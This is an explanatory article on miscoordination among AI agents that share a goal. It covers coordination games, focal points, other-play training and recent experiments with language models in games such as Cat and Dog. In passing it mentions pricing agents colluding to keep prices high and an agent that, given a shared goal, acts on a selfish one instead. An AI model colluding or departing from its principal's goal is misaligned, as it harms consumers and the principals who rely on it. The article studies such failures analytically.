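# Miscoordination: when AI agents with shared goals still fail to coordinate

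## What miscoordination means

Miscoordination occurs when agents that want the same outcome fail to act in ways that fit together. For example, suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Both want to avoid a crash and both drive well, but one learned to keep left and the other to keep right, so they end up on the same side. The two rules are equally safe when everyone follows the same one, so the danger comes only from mixing them.

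AI agents can fail in the same way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a large language model (the kind of system behind today's chatbots) together with software that lets the model repeatedly plan a step towards its task, act through its tools and observe the result. Researchers call the person or organisation that an agent acts for its *principal*. A shop that uses an agent to reorder stock is that agent's principal, and it may be the principal of fifty other agents too.

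Reid and colleagues use "plan" to mean only that an agent produces output we would associate with planning if it came from a person. Similarly, we can say that an agent "wants" an outcome if it acts so as to bring it about. An agent whose principal has told it to pursue a goal may or may not want the goal in this sense, and the difference is important.

### Identical preferences

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on whether we want the agents to cooperate and, if we do, how far their goals agree. In miscoordination, we want the agents to cooperate and their goals agree fully, but they still fail. Hammond (2023), in an earlier talk with the same title, described this as everyone being on the same team but, for whatever reason, being unable to work together.

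Under the formal definition, agents miscoordinate when, "despite a mutual and clear objective", they cannot coordinate their behaviour to achieve it. Agents fully agree on an objective when they rank every possible outcome in the same order, as two team-mates do if they win a prize together or not at all. Game theorists call this a *common-interest game*, where a "game" is any situation in which the result depends on what several parties choose. Two agents who each want a prize that only one can win do not qualify. Their goals are symmetric, in that swapping the names turns a description of one into a description of the other, but the outcome the first agent likes best is the one the second likes least.

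People seldom have exactly the same goals. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two players on a sports team who both want to win the match, but who may each also care who scores the winning point. That small difference is enough to make theirs a *mixed-motive game*, in which preferences overlap without being the same. Identical goals are much easier to arrange with software, since a principal can give any number of agents exactly the same goal. Hammond and colleagues' definition also covers agents whose goals are *approximately* identical, and they note that miscoordination can occur wherever agents share a large part of their goals.

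Identical preferences make it possible to say how badly a group has done. If all the agents rank outcomes alike, a single number can stand for how good a result is for every one of them. Write *a* for a combination of choices, one per agent, and *U(a)* for the value of its result. Then

shortfall = (the highest *U* that any combination could reach) − *U(a)*.

If passing safely is worth 1 and crashing is worth 0, the drivers score 1 when both keep left or both keep right. They score 0 when one keeps left and the other keeps right, which is the largest possible shortfall. Most tasks allow partial success. Agents that finish 150 jobs when they could have finished 200 between them have also miscoordinated, by the report's definition, but their shortfall is only 50 jobs.

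The measure above doesn't work when preferences differ, because there is no longer one best outcome. There is instead a set of outcomes, called the Pareto frontier, from which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In a common-interest game, this set contains only the best result, which is why the measure is so simple. Hammond and colleagues define *conflict* broadly as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off this frontier, which includes an overfished lake as well as a war. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, such as pricing programs that jointly keep petrol prices high.

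### Where agents share a goal

The most likely setting for miscoordination is a single principal running several agents on one job. Hammond and colleagues give three reasons a principal might do this instead of relying on one agent: parts of the job may have to happen in different places at the same time, the whole job may be too complex for one agent, or the principal may want some agents to carry on if others fail. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a recent example. The company gave 45 agents, each on its own virtual machine, the same prompt to find security flaws in a set of 15 open-source software projects. The agents had a shared forum for dividing up the work.

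The other setting has several principals with nearly the same aims. Suppose two self-driving cars from different makers each carry a passenger in a hurry, and either car might gain a few seconds by taking a risk to overtake. A collision would be so much worse for both than losing those few seconds that, for most purposes, the cars have the same goal.

The number of principals matters most when someone tries to repair the failure. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those in which one organisation governs every agent, those in which several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. If half of a single organisation's agents keep left and half keep right, the organisation can change half of them. Two carmakers with the same problem have to negotiate, and on the open internet there may be nobody to negotiate with.

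The easier case is the more common one for now. Most multi-agent systems today are teams run by a single principal, but systems that mix the agents of many principals are beginning to appear, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals that closed in August 2026. The foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* also describes a shift from mainly cooperative interactions to mixed-motive ones. If that is right, pure common-interest games will make up a smaller share of agents' interactions, though their number may not fall.

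The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) states that the most important cooperation failures occur between agents with different objectives, and that work on the fully cooperative setting is therefore much less likely to score well. The 2026 call's summary of the 2025 report lists conflict and collusion but omits miscoordination. These priorities reflect a judgement about which failures would do the most harm, and are not evidence that agents with a shared goal work together well.

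### How agents with one goal come to fail

Hammond and colleagues name three sources of miscoordination. The drivers illustrate the first, *incompatible strategies*, in which each agent's strategy works well on its own but conflicts with the other's when they interact. Designers avoid this problem in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games have a strategy that guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so a team can perfect a chess program without knowing whom it will face. Agents with a shared goal have no such guarantee, because there may be a vast number of good joint solutions that fail if each agent follows a different one. The problem is worse when each agent sees only part of the situation. Hammond and colleagues produced a failure of this type with language models that had learned the driving conventions of two different countries.

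*Credit assignment* is the problem of learning which agent's actions caused a shared result. Many AI systems learn by trial and error, repeating what went well and avoiding what went badly. Suppose two robots learning to carry a crate drop it because one let go too early. Both receive the same bad result, so the robot that held on correctly can't directly tell that its grip was fine, and may adjust the wrong thing. Its partner is changing too, so the lesson may be out of date by the next attempt. Agents with different principals may also never have trained together, so they must apply what they learned with familiar partners to a stranger.

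The remaining source is *limited interaction*. Agents that have met only a few times, or never, have little shared history to learn from. They need another way to exchange information, such as a message or an outside signal that both can see, like a traffic light that shows two drivers which of them should go. Sometimes they can't do this either, because they must decide in a split second or because communicating would take too many resources. *Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of working with an independently developed partner at the first meeting.

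The report's directions for remedies answer to these sources fairly directly:

- **Communication.** If agents have the same preferences and can talk, one of them can announce what it will do and the rest can follow. The leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to depart from the plan. The agents still need to tie the same words to the same actions, which is not a given if their designers have equipped them with different tools, and safety-critical systems may need fixed protocols for what agents send each other and when.
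- **Norms and conventions.** Where talk is impossible or insufficient, a rule that everyone already follows can take its place. Designers can choose such a rule in advance, or the agents may settle on one over time. A rule that settled in one population of agents may of course clash with the rule of another.
- **Modelling other agents.** An agent that can predict its partner can fit its own action to the prediction. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents derived from the same underlying model may find this easier, since each resembles what it has to predict.

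### The expectation that capability will help

Hammond and colleagues consider miscoordination the simplest of the three failure modes and the one most likely to fade. They think it reasonable to expect that improvements in general capabilities, including communication and reasoning about others, will tend to address it, though it may still present risks in the near term. Their reasoning starts from the example of a leader who announces a plan. Agents with the same goal have no motive to deceive each other, so coordination is a matter of communicating information, and advanced AI systems are very good at sending and absorbing it. The remaining failures should occur when the situation is too complex, the time too short or the information too private for agents to use that ability.

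They don't expect conflict and collusion to lessen in the same way as agents become more capable. In those cases, the agents' own objectives are at odds with the outcome we want, and more capable agents may do more harm in pursuing them. For example, a pricing program that gets better at increasing profit may also get better at forming a cartel.

*Institutional AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between miscoordination and conflict or collusion. It calls miscoordination a "proper failure", in which agents simply do not reach their objectives, while conflict and collusion follow from what the agents are trying to maximise. On this view, technical measures such as standard protocols, shared conventions and better error handling can reduce miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues are also optimistic, but they expect much of the improvement to come with better models, whereas a protocol has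 to be written by somebody and adopted by others.

The strength of that expectation depends on what "capability" means. If it includes skill at coordinating with others, more capable agents will coordinate better almost by definition. The claim that needs testing is that agents also get better at coordinating as they improve at the skills developers train for, such as writing software or solving mathematical problems. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that models more capable in execution "are not necessarily more coordinated", but it was discussing agents with contradictory instructions, which is a case of conflict rather than miscoordination. The argument from honest communication also holds only if agents know when they need to coordinate and on what, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a driver who doesn't know that some countries drive on the other side of the road has no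 reason to ask which side to use.

### Three causes of the same shortfall

Hammond and colleagues exclude failures caused by agents' incompetence or vulnerability from their three failure modes, and discuss them under "risk factors", mechanisms that can contribute to a failure. Yet they measure miscoordination by how far a group falls below its best joint result, and a group can fall short for reasons that have little to do with incompatible plans. This problem with the definition affects how to interpret almost every experiment on the subject.

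The drivers in the earlier example may crash for three different reasons, though the wreck and the score look the same in each case. Their plans may be incompatible, because one keeps left and the other keeps right, even if each follows its own rule perfectly. Both may keep left but still crash because one misjudges the width of the road, which is incompetence. Or both may know the rule and have the skill to follow it, but one, instructed to get everybody home safely, in effect drives to get home first. That driver is not pursuing the goal it was given.

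The last case is especially awkward for the definition because the goal a principal assigns differs from the goal an agent acts on. The two drivers miscoordinated if we infer their preferences from their instructions, which were identical, but they were never in a common-interest game if we infer their preferences from their behaviour. Experimenters can observe both, but they have no independent record of what a language model prefers. The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes an agent's *capabilities*, what it is able to do, from its *propensities*, what it tends to do. In these terms, an incompetent driver lacks a capability, while a driver who could cooperate and does not has the wrong propensity.

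Each cause also gives a different reason to trust or doubt the optimistic forecast. Incompetence should shrink as models improve, on almost any task. It is harder to predict whether incompatible plans will become less common. A driver can't work out which side of the road a stranger will choose through driving skill alone. Similarly, agents need to communicate, predict each other's choices or share a convention, and where they can't, improvement may be slow or may not happen. Greater capability doesn't guarantee that agents will become either more or less likely to act on the shared goal, because an agent's tendencies depend on how its developers trained it and how its principal set up the task.

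Most studies report only how well the group did, but telling the causes apart requires an experiment designed to do so. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had software take over one half of the exchange between agents at a time to see whether a team failed because its members could not do the work or because they did not share what they knew. The Cooperative AI Foundation also warns that agents too unskilled to pursue a goal strategically may look cooperative, which may falsely reassure observers. A poor team score is evidence of incompatible plans only when the experiment gives some reason to rule out the other two causes.

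## Why a shared goal does not settle the plan

The two drivers on the narrow road face the smallest game in which agents with a shared goal have more than one best plan. Each number below is the value of a result to both of them:

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **First driver keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Formally, a combination *a\** is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every other choice *b* open to that player,

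*Uᵢ*(*a\**) ≥ *Uᵢ*(*a\** with *i* switching to *b*).

In a common-interest game every player has the same *U*, so the combination of choices with the highest *U* is always an equilibrium, because no player can raise *U* by switching. Left–left and right–right are both equilibria here, but left–right is not, since either driver could avoid the crash by switching sides.

If each driver tosses a coin, they match with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½. This is also an equilibrium, because left and right each work half the time against a partner who tosses a coin, so neither driver can gain by doing something else. The game therefore has three equilibria, and in one of them the drivers crash half the time. *Equilibrium selection* is the problem of which equilibrium the players will, or should, play. Even a driver who reasons perfectly and works out all three has no grounds for keeping left, because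 any argument for left is an equally good argument for right.

A coin game illustrates the guarantee available in chess and other *zero-sum* games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Two players each show a coin, and the first wins a point from the second if the faches match but loses a point if they differ. A player who shows heads half the time, at random, breaks even on average whatever the opponent does. A driver who keeps left has no such protection, because the other driver may keep right. The most a driver can guarantee alone is a ½ chance of avoiding a crash, by tossing a coin to choose a side. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) adds that optimal strategies in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, so if there are several equilibria, each player can follow a different one and the result is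 still an equilibrium. This is not true of driving, where two drivers crash if one follows the keep-left equilibrium and the other follows the keep-right one.

### When the best plan is the risky one

The drivers' trouble comes from a tie, so we might expect it to vanish when one equilibrium is better for everybody. The *stag hunt*, which goes back to Rousseau, is the standard counterexample. Two hunters separately decide what to hunt. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch hares alone, and catches more without competition. The first number in each cell is the first hunter's payoff:

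| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both hunters hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and both hunters prefer the first. If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 4*p* on average and hunting hare is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Stag is the better choice only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3. A hunter who thinks the other is 60% likely to hunt stag should therefore hunt hare, even though both would be better off hunting stag.

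Harsanyi and Selten (1988) named the two considerations in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if everyone does better in it than in any other, as with the stag. Roughly, it is *risk-dominant* if it is the safer bet for a player who is unsure what the others will do. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does better on average against a partner who is equally likely to do either. Hare earns 2.5 and stag earns 2, so hare is risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance when the two conflict, but Harsanyi reversed this in 1995.

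The stag hunt is not strictly a common-interest game, because the hunters rank the mismatches differently. If one hunts stag and the other hare, the first gets nothing and the second gets 3. Suppose the hunters pool their catch and divide it equally, with a stag worth 4 to each hunter and every hare hunter adding 2 to the pool. Their preferences are now identical. A mismatch gives them 1 each, and stag is worth choosing whenever the other hunter picks it with probability above 1/4. More generally, payoff dominance and risk dominance never conflict in a two-by-two common-interest game.

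They can conflict in larger groups, though. Suppose ten hunters pool their catch and a stag takes all ten. A hunter who switches from hare to stag takes 0.2 from everyone's share, and adds 4 to it only if the other nine are all hunting stag. If each of the nine hunts stag independently with probability *q*, the switch is worthwhile when 4*q*⁹ > 0.2, so *q* must be above about 0.72. A large team may therefore have good reason to play safe even if its members want the same thing.

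### The minimum-effort experiments

People behave much as this arithmetic suggests. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 students choose an "effort" from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, gives the payoff rule. In each round, a student earned, in dollars,

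0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. There are seven equilibria in which everybody makes the same choice, and all the students would rank them in the same order. As in the stag hunt, they would rank the outcomes where their choices differ differently, because a student who chooses low effort keeps the money that higher effort would have cost.

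The students' first choices varied widely. After each round they learned only the group's minimum, and within ten rounds 72% were choosing an effort of 1, the worst of the seven equilibria. They understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose 7 immediately, and 96% were choosing it by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

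Group size made a great difference. In fixed pairs with the same payoffs, 90% of students reached the highest effort within seven rounds. An extra unit of effort costs 10 cents and returns 20 cents only if everyone else goes at least as high, so it is worthwhile on average if the chance of that is above 50%. In a pair, that chance depends on one partner, but in a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each of the other 14 must be more than 95% likely to go at least as high. Di Girolamo (2015) compared groups of three and six in the same game and also found that the smaller groups coordinated more easily.

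Crawford attributes the collapse to *strategic uncertainty*, meaning that the players don't know what the others will do. Unlike the drivers who crashed, the students ended up making compatible choices, but they settled on a plan that all of them liked less than another available one. A researcher who checks only whether agents' actions match would count this as a success.

In a companion set of experiments, van Huyck and colleagues paid students for staying close to their group's *median* effort. First-round medians differed between groups, but almost every group of nine settled on the equilibrium at its own first median within five or ten rounds. The chance result of the first round served as a precedent. Players who meet only once have no precedent, so they need another way to pick the same equilibrium.

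### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a problem in which two people share a goal but have no agreed plan. Suppose you have to meet a stranger in New York tomorrow but can't contact them to arrange a time or place. When Schelling put this question to his students in an informal survey, many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station, according to the American Economic Association's *Testing one of the Nobel laureate's biggest ideas*. Such an answer is a *focal point*, an option that stands out to everyone, so that each person expects the others to choose it.

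Payoffs alone can't identify a focal point. Any street corner in New York would have worked equally well if both people had gone there, so a table of payoffs would list thousands of identical options. The students' shared background made one place stand out. Schelling told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond (2005) that many of them were at Yale in the 1950s, when most New England colleges admitted only men or only women and couples needed somewhere to meet. Someone who understood the game perfectly but didn't know the dating habits of Yale students would have had to guess.

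A focal point is a choice that people expect others to make too, and it can differ from the first one that comes to mind. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) asked people to name a year, and many gave their birth year. When people were instead paid for matching an unknown partner, most chose 1990, the year of the experiment. Language models may share focal points because they learn from much of the same text, and experimenters have begun to test whether they do.

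Thinking alike does not help when agents need to choose differently. Crawford compares two drivers who meet head-on with two who meet at a crossroads, where one must go and the other must stop. "Everyone keep left" works for the first pair, but "everyone go" makes the second pair crash. A traditional analysis would miss this difference and treat the games as equivalent, because their payoffs are the same except for the names of the actions. A traffic light solves the crossroads problem by giving the two drivers different roles. Agents built on the same model may find it easier to predict each other, as Hammond and colleagues suggest, but that does not give them different roles. Two copies of a program that never acts at random will keep to the same side of the road, but if they see the same things at a crossroads, they will both go or both stop.

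### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a lever game to study what strangers can do without a shared culture to draw on. Two players each pull one of ten levers, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. The levers have no names or positions that both players can refer to. If every lever gives a reward of 1, the players can only pick at random, and their average reward is 0.1.

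Now suppose one of the levers gives a reward of 0.9 instead. The other nine still look alike, so two players who each pick one of those match about one time in nine and get 0.11 on average. But the 0.9 lever is unique, so both players can pick it and get 0.9 every time. Lowering the reward on one lever therefore lets two strangers get much more than they could when all ten levers were identical.

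The usual way of training game-playing programs misses this solution. In *self-play*, one learning program controls both players and adjusts their strategies to raise the score. In the lever game, it settles at random on one of the nine levers that pay 1, then scores perfectly with itself. Researchers expose the problem with *cross-play*, pairing agents from separate training runs. Those agents match about one time in nine. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that learn through self-play to avoid collisions by swerving. Each run settles on left or right at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time. More training of the same kind would not help, since the agents already get the highest possible score in training.

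Hu and colleagues' alternative, *other-play*, trains an agent with a partner that follows the same strategy under shuffled names. The rule is to choose the joint strategy π = (π¹, π²) that maximises

E[*J*(π¹, φ(π²))],

where *J* is the expected score and φ is a relabelling picked at random from all those that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ can swap any of the nine levers that pay 1. An agent that favours one of them finds its partner on the same lever only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, so it scores 0.9 and wins.

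Other-play works only if the designers on both sides have agreed beforehand to use it. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever earns nothing if its partner was trained by ordinary self-play. As Treutlein and colleagues note, the best reply to a population of such partners is to pick one of the other nine levers at random. Other-play also requires a list of the game's symmetries, which Hu and colleagues supplied themselves. The designers therefore still have to coordinate, but on a training method instead of a lever. This is progress, because one agreement can cover many games that nobody has seen yet.

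Hu and colleagues also tried other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and share information through a limited number of hints. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 in cross-play. In one pair, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second". The colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them during training, which raised the cross-play score to 15.32 while barely lowering the self-play score. Training agents to predict whether their cards were playable did slightly better on its own, at 17.65, and combining the two methods raised the score to 22.07. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The club members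 had not agreed to any training rule, so the method may be useful beyond the case the theory covers, though the sample is small.

Other-play can still fail when strategies tie. Suppose two agents score only if they pull the same lever, and two levers are worth 1 point while a third is worth 0.5. Choosing between the two 1-point levers at random scores 1 half the time, and the third lever scores 0.5 every time, so both strategies are equally good under other-play. If one designer's agent uses the first strategy and the other's uses the second, they score nothing. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play is therefore not optimal in general, and suggest that ties may also explain why other-play agents scored about 8 points lower in Hanabi with strangers than with their own partners. They also prove that adding a shared tie-breaking rule fixes this flaw. But zero-shot coordination was meant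 to work without shared arbitrary rules, so they conclude that the problem needs a new definition, in which designers may share high-level ideas but not code or settings.

### What an announcement can settle

All of these difficulties arise because the players can't talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, find it surprising that game theorists pay so much attention to silent coordination, since people who need to coordinate usually can and do talk. In their example, two colleagues want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. The station is the focal point because, like the 0.9 lever, it stands out while the better options look alike. Meeting there is worth 1 to each of them, but if one says "I'm off to Eatery 2", they each get 3.

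Farrell and Rabin explain why the listener should believe that sentence, even though saying it takes no effort and binds nobody. It is *self-committing* because a speaker who expects to be believed does best by going to Eatery 2. It is also *self-signalling* because the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. Someone going to Eatery 3 would gain nothing by sending a friend to Eatery 2.

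The argument is weaker in the stag hunt. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, but a hunter who plans to catch hares also wants the other to believe it, since a hare hunter gets 3 if the other hunts stag and only 2 if both hunt hares. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the other hunter should disregard the message. Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk would help a good deal anyway. If the hunters pool their catch, a hunter set on hares gets 1 when the other hunts stag and 2 when the other hunts hares, and so does better by being honest.

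Even when honest agents have a channel and the time to use it, one of them has to speak first. If both announce different plans at once, each may switch to the other's plan, like two people on a pavement who keep stepping the same way. Farrell and Rabin expect agents with identical interests to resolve this if they can keep talking for long enough.

Reasoning alone also cannot supply the shared meanings that an announcement needs. Rational players can always treat every message as noise, or take "left" to mean right, so long as everyone does the same. Farrell and Rabin avoid this problem by assuming that the players already share a rich language. But a shared language is itself a convention, and a visitor to Greece may hear *ne*, which means yes, as no. Language models already have most of this convention, which is a strong reason to expect them to coordinate better than the lever-pullers.

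Agents also cannot settle choices that none of them thinks to raise. Two agents writing a program together might agree on who writes which file without mentioning that one measures distances in metres and the other in feet. Real jobs contain many such choices, and each one that nobody raises is another coordination problem like the drivers' game. If two agents each pick at random between two options on ten such choices, they match on all ten about one time in a thousand.

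## Experiments with agents that cannot talk

Hammond and colleagues tested the driving example in an experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A separate model described road scenes to both copies, and each chose an action on its own. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while untuned models failed in 2 of 40. Since the untuned models usually succeeded, the failures probably didn't come from an inability to do the task. But Hammond and colleagues chose the opposing rules themselves, so the result is evidence that such clashes can happen but doesn't show how often they do.

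In December 2025, two driverless Waymo taxis touched while turning round on a dead-end street in San Francisco, and a third could not get past, according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. Waymo called it "minor contact at low speed". This is weak evidence of miscoordination, because one car may have misjudged a distance, and two cars that stop after a bump will block a narrow street whatever caused the bump.

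### The Cat and Dog game

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, let the models choose the convention. They used nine small games and studied one called Cat and Dog most closely. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can remove the wall for a 5-point penalty, or signal without a penalty by turning on a light on Bob's side or leaving it off. Either player can also end the game for a small reward of 1 point if Alice does it or 0.5 if Bob does.

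Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. Suppose Alice uses the light instead, and Bob reads it correctly with probability *p*. The average score is then

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10,

which is more than 5 only if *p* is above 0.75. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, so a stranger has no better than an even chance of reading the light correctly, and signalling to one is worth 0 on average. Two players with an agreed code would score 10 every time, but two strangers should remove the wall.

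Hayler and colleagues told the models how the scoring worked and asked them to aim for a high score with independently developed partners. Pairs of different models still scored well below 5. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and considered the guaranteed 5 points. It then turned on the light for a cat, reasoning that this was the usual pairing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the "natural convention" was for the light to mean a dog. Gemini 3 Pro always used the same code, so it did well when paired with itself.

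Some of the other failures were simpler. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw. No partner could have learned anything from that signal, so this looks more like incompetence than a clash of plans. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe answer and almost always removed the wall. Qwen3-14B did so even though it is about one-seventieth the size of Qwen3-Max-Thinking and worse at mathematics and coding. But the small models' grasp of the problem does not seem firm, because they removed the wall less often when Hayler and colleagues replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, which left the payoffs unchanged.

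Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical copy, so a model with a stable idea of the natural code could safely use it. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for either animal.

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each played all nine games with a copy of itself, and both had high failure rates in seven of them. The rates in those seven games ranged from 4% to 53%, and even 4% counted as high because Hayler and colleagues wanted rates near zero in games this easy. These results don't measure how well different models would coordinate with each other. One of the two games that went well involves passing through a narrow tunnel. Hayler and colleagues based it on a 2024 video of two Waymo cars that each kept trying to let the other through. That incident is a clearer case of miscoordination than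 the San Francisco standoff.

The games are tiny, but the same kind of failure appeared in a reduced version of Hanabi. Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that pointed at two cards, one of them useless. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would hint only at playable cards, played the useless one and lost the game.

Agents that wrote a program in advance, instead of choosing one move at a time, did even worse with unfamiliar partners. Five models each wrote Cat and Dog programs that covered both roles. A program averaged 9.75 points when it played both roles and −0.51 when paired with another model's program. Many programs relied on an ordering of the words, but the ordering differed between programs. Some matched "cat" with "on" as the first item of each pair, while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and matched "cat" with "off".

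### Reasoning effort and newer models

If general capability cured miscoordination, as Hammond and colleagues expect, we would hope to see models do better at Cat and Dog when they think for longer. GPT-5 mini did worse: its average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that with more effort, the smaller models were more likely to imagine a shared convention and assume that their partner would follow it. Three larger and more recent models did improve. The table gives the share of trials in which each one, playing Alice, removed the wall:

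| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Claude Opus 5 improved greatly, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro had relied on its own code, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored exactly 5 in all twenty of its games as Alice, which is what removing the wall every time would give. The game's arithmetic is trivial for all these models, so the differences probably come from whether a model recognizes that its partner has no reason to use the same code. Hayler and colleagues couldn't distinguish a failure to recognize this from weakness at predicting a partner's beliefs.

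### Questions with a focal point

Trusting its sense of what is natural makes a model do badly in Cat and Dog, but it is the best strategy available in some other games. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that economists had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the version that tests coordination, two players score only if they give the same answer, so they need a focal point. The paper measures success as the chance that two randomly chosen respondents agree, multiplied by the number of options. Random answers score about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

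Models often matched or beat people. On the Amsterdam questions, people trying to coordinate scored 1.85, Meta's Llama models scored 2.24 among themselves and Alibaba's Qwen models scored 1.92. A mixed pool of seven models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI also did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions.

The mixed pool did worst where people shared an obvious preference. People trying to match a partner overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from five times of the week, while models split between two answers. When the options were winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people converged on money and scored 4.33. Models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than when they picked with no partner to match. Aharon and colleagues attribute many of these gaps to culture, but doubt that culture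 explains the preference for money. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime, a focal point few people would think of.

Here too, more reasoning did not reliably help when Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. The larger model often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the options, so choosing the first one would not lead two agents to the same answer.

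Using a larger model helped more clearly in a bargaining game, where each player assigns each disc in a set to one side or the other and both lose points on any disc they disagree about. When the models were paired with data from human players, replacing GPT-oss-20B with GPT-oss-120B raised the pair's combined average from about 47 points to 61. The players' interests partly conflict in this game, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents with a shared goal.

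### When labels and similar models help

The models did well on Aharon and colleagues' questions and badly in Cat and Dog partly because of what the options were called. "Saturday night" and "win money" have many associations, and models that learned from similar text are likely to share some of them, but a light has no comparable association with a cat or a dog.

One of Hayler and colleagues' other games supports this explanation. Its structure is almost the same as that of Cat and Dog, with a safe option worth 8 points and two incompatible codes worth 10. In this game, though, the first player holds a card numbered 1 or 2 and signals by playing A or C. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 points because they independently settled on A for 1 and C for 2. Other-play, which ignores labels, would have chosen the safe option and scored 8.

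Labels can also create a coordination problem by leading agents to different choices. In another game, one lever had the highest payoff and would have been the obvious choice, but a different lever had a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the highest payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

Similarity between agents helps them coordinate for much the same reason that shared labels do. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family agree more often than those in a mixed group. But similar agents can still fail to coordinate. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each failed at several games when paired with a copy of itself.

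The games also differ in the penalty for a mistake. On a five-option question, a score of 2.24 means that two respondents agree about 45% of the time, more than twice as often as by chance. This is a good result when a mismatch earns nothing and there is no safe alternative. In Cat and Dog, a wrong guess loses 10 points and the players could have had 5 for certain, so an agent must be much surer of its partner before relying on a focal point.

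### Giving agents the same rule

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short text that each adds to its own agent's prompt. Their hand-written version instructs the agent to avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. To test for this, the agent checks whether a different, equivalent code could replace the one it plans to use, and whether the two players' roles could be swapped. The definition is close to a plain-English version of other-play.

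Hayler and colleagues tested the definition in Cat and Dog by pairing four models from different companies in all sixteen combinations. Every game with the definition scored a perfect 5, compared with an average of about 3.3 across the combinations without it. Worked examples of good coordination from other games raised the average only to about 4.3, and with five games per combination, that difference could be due to chance.

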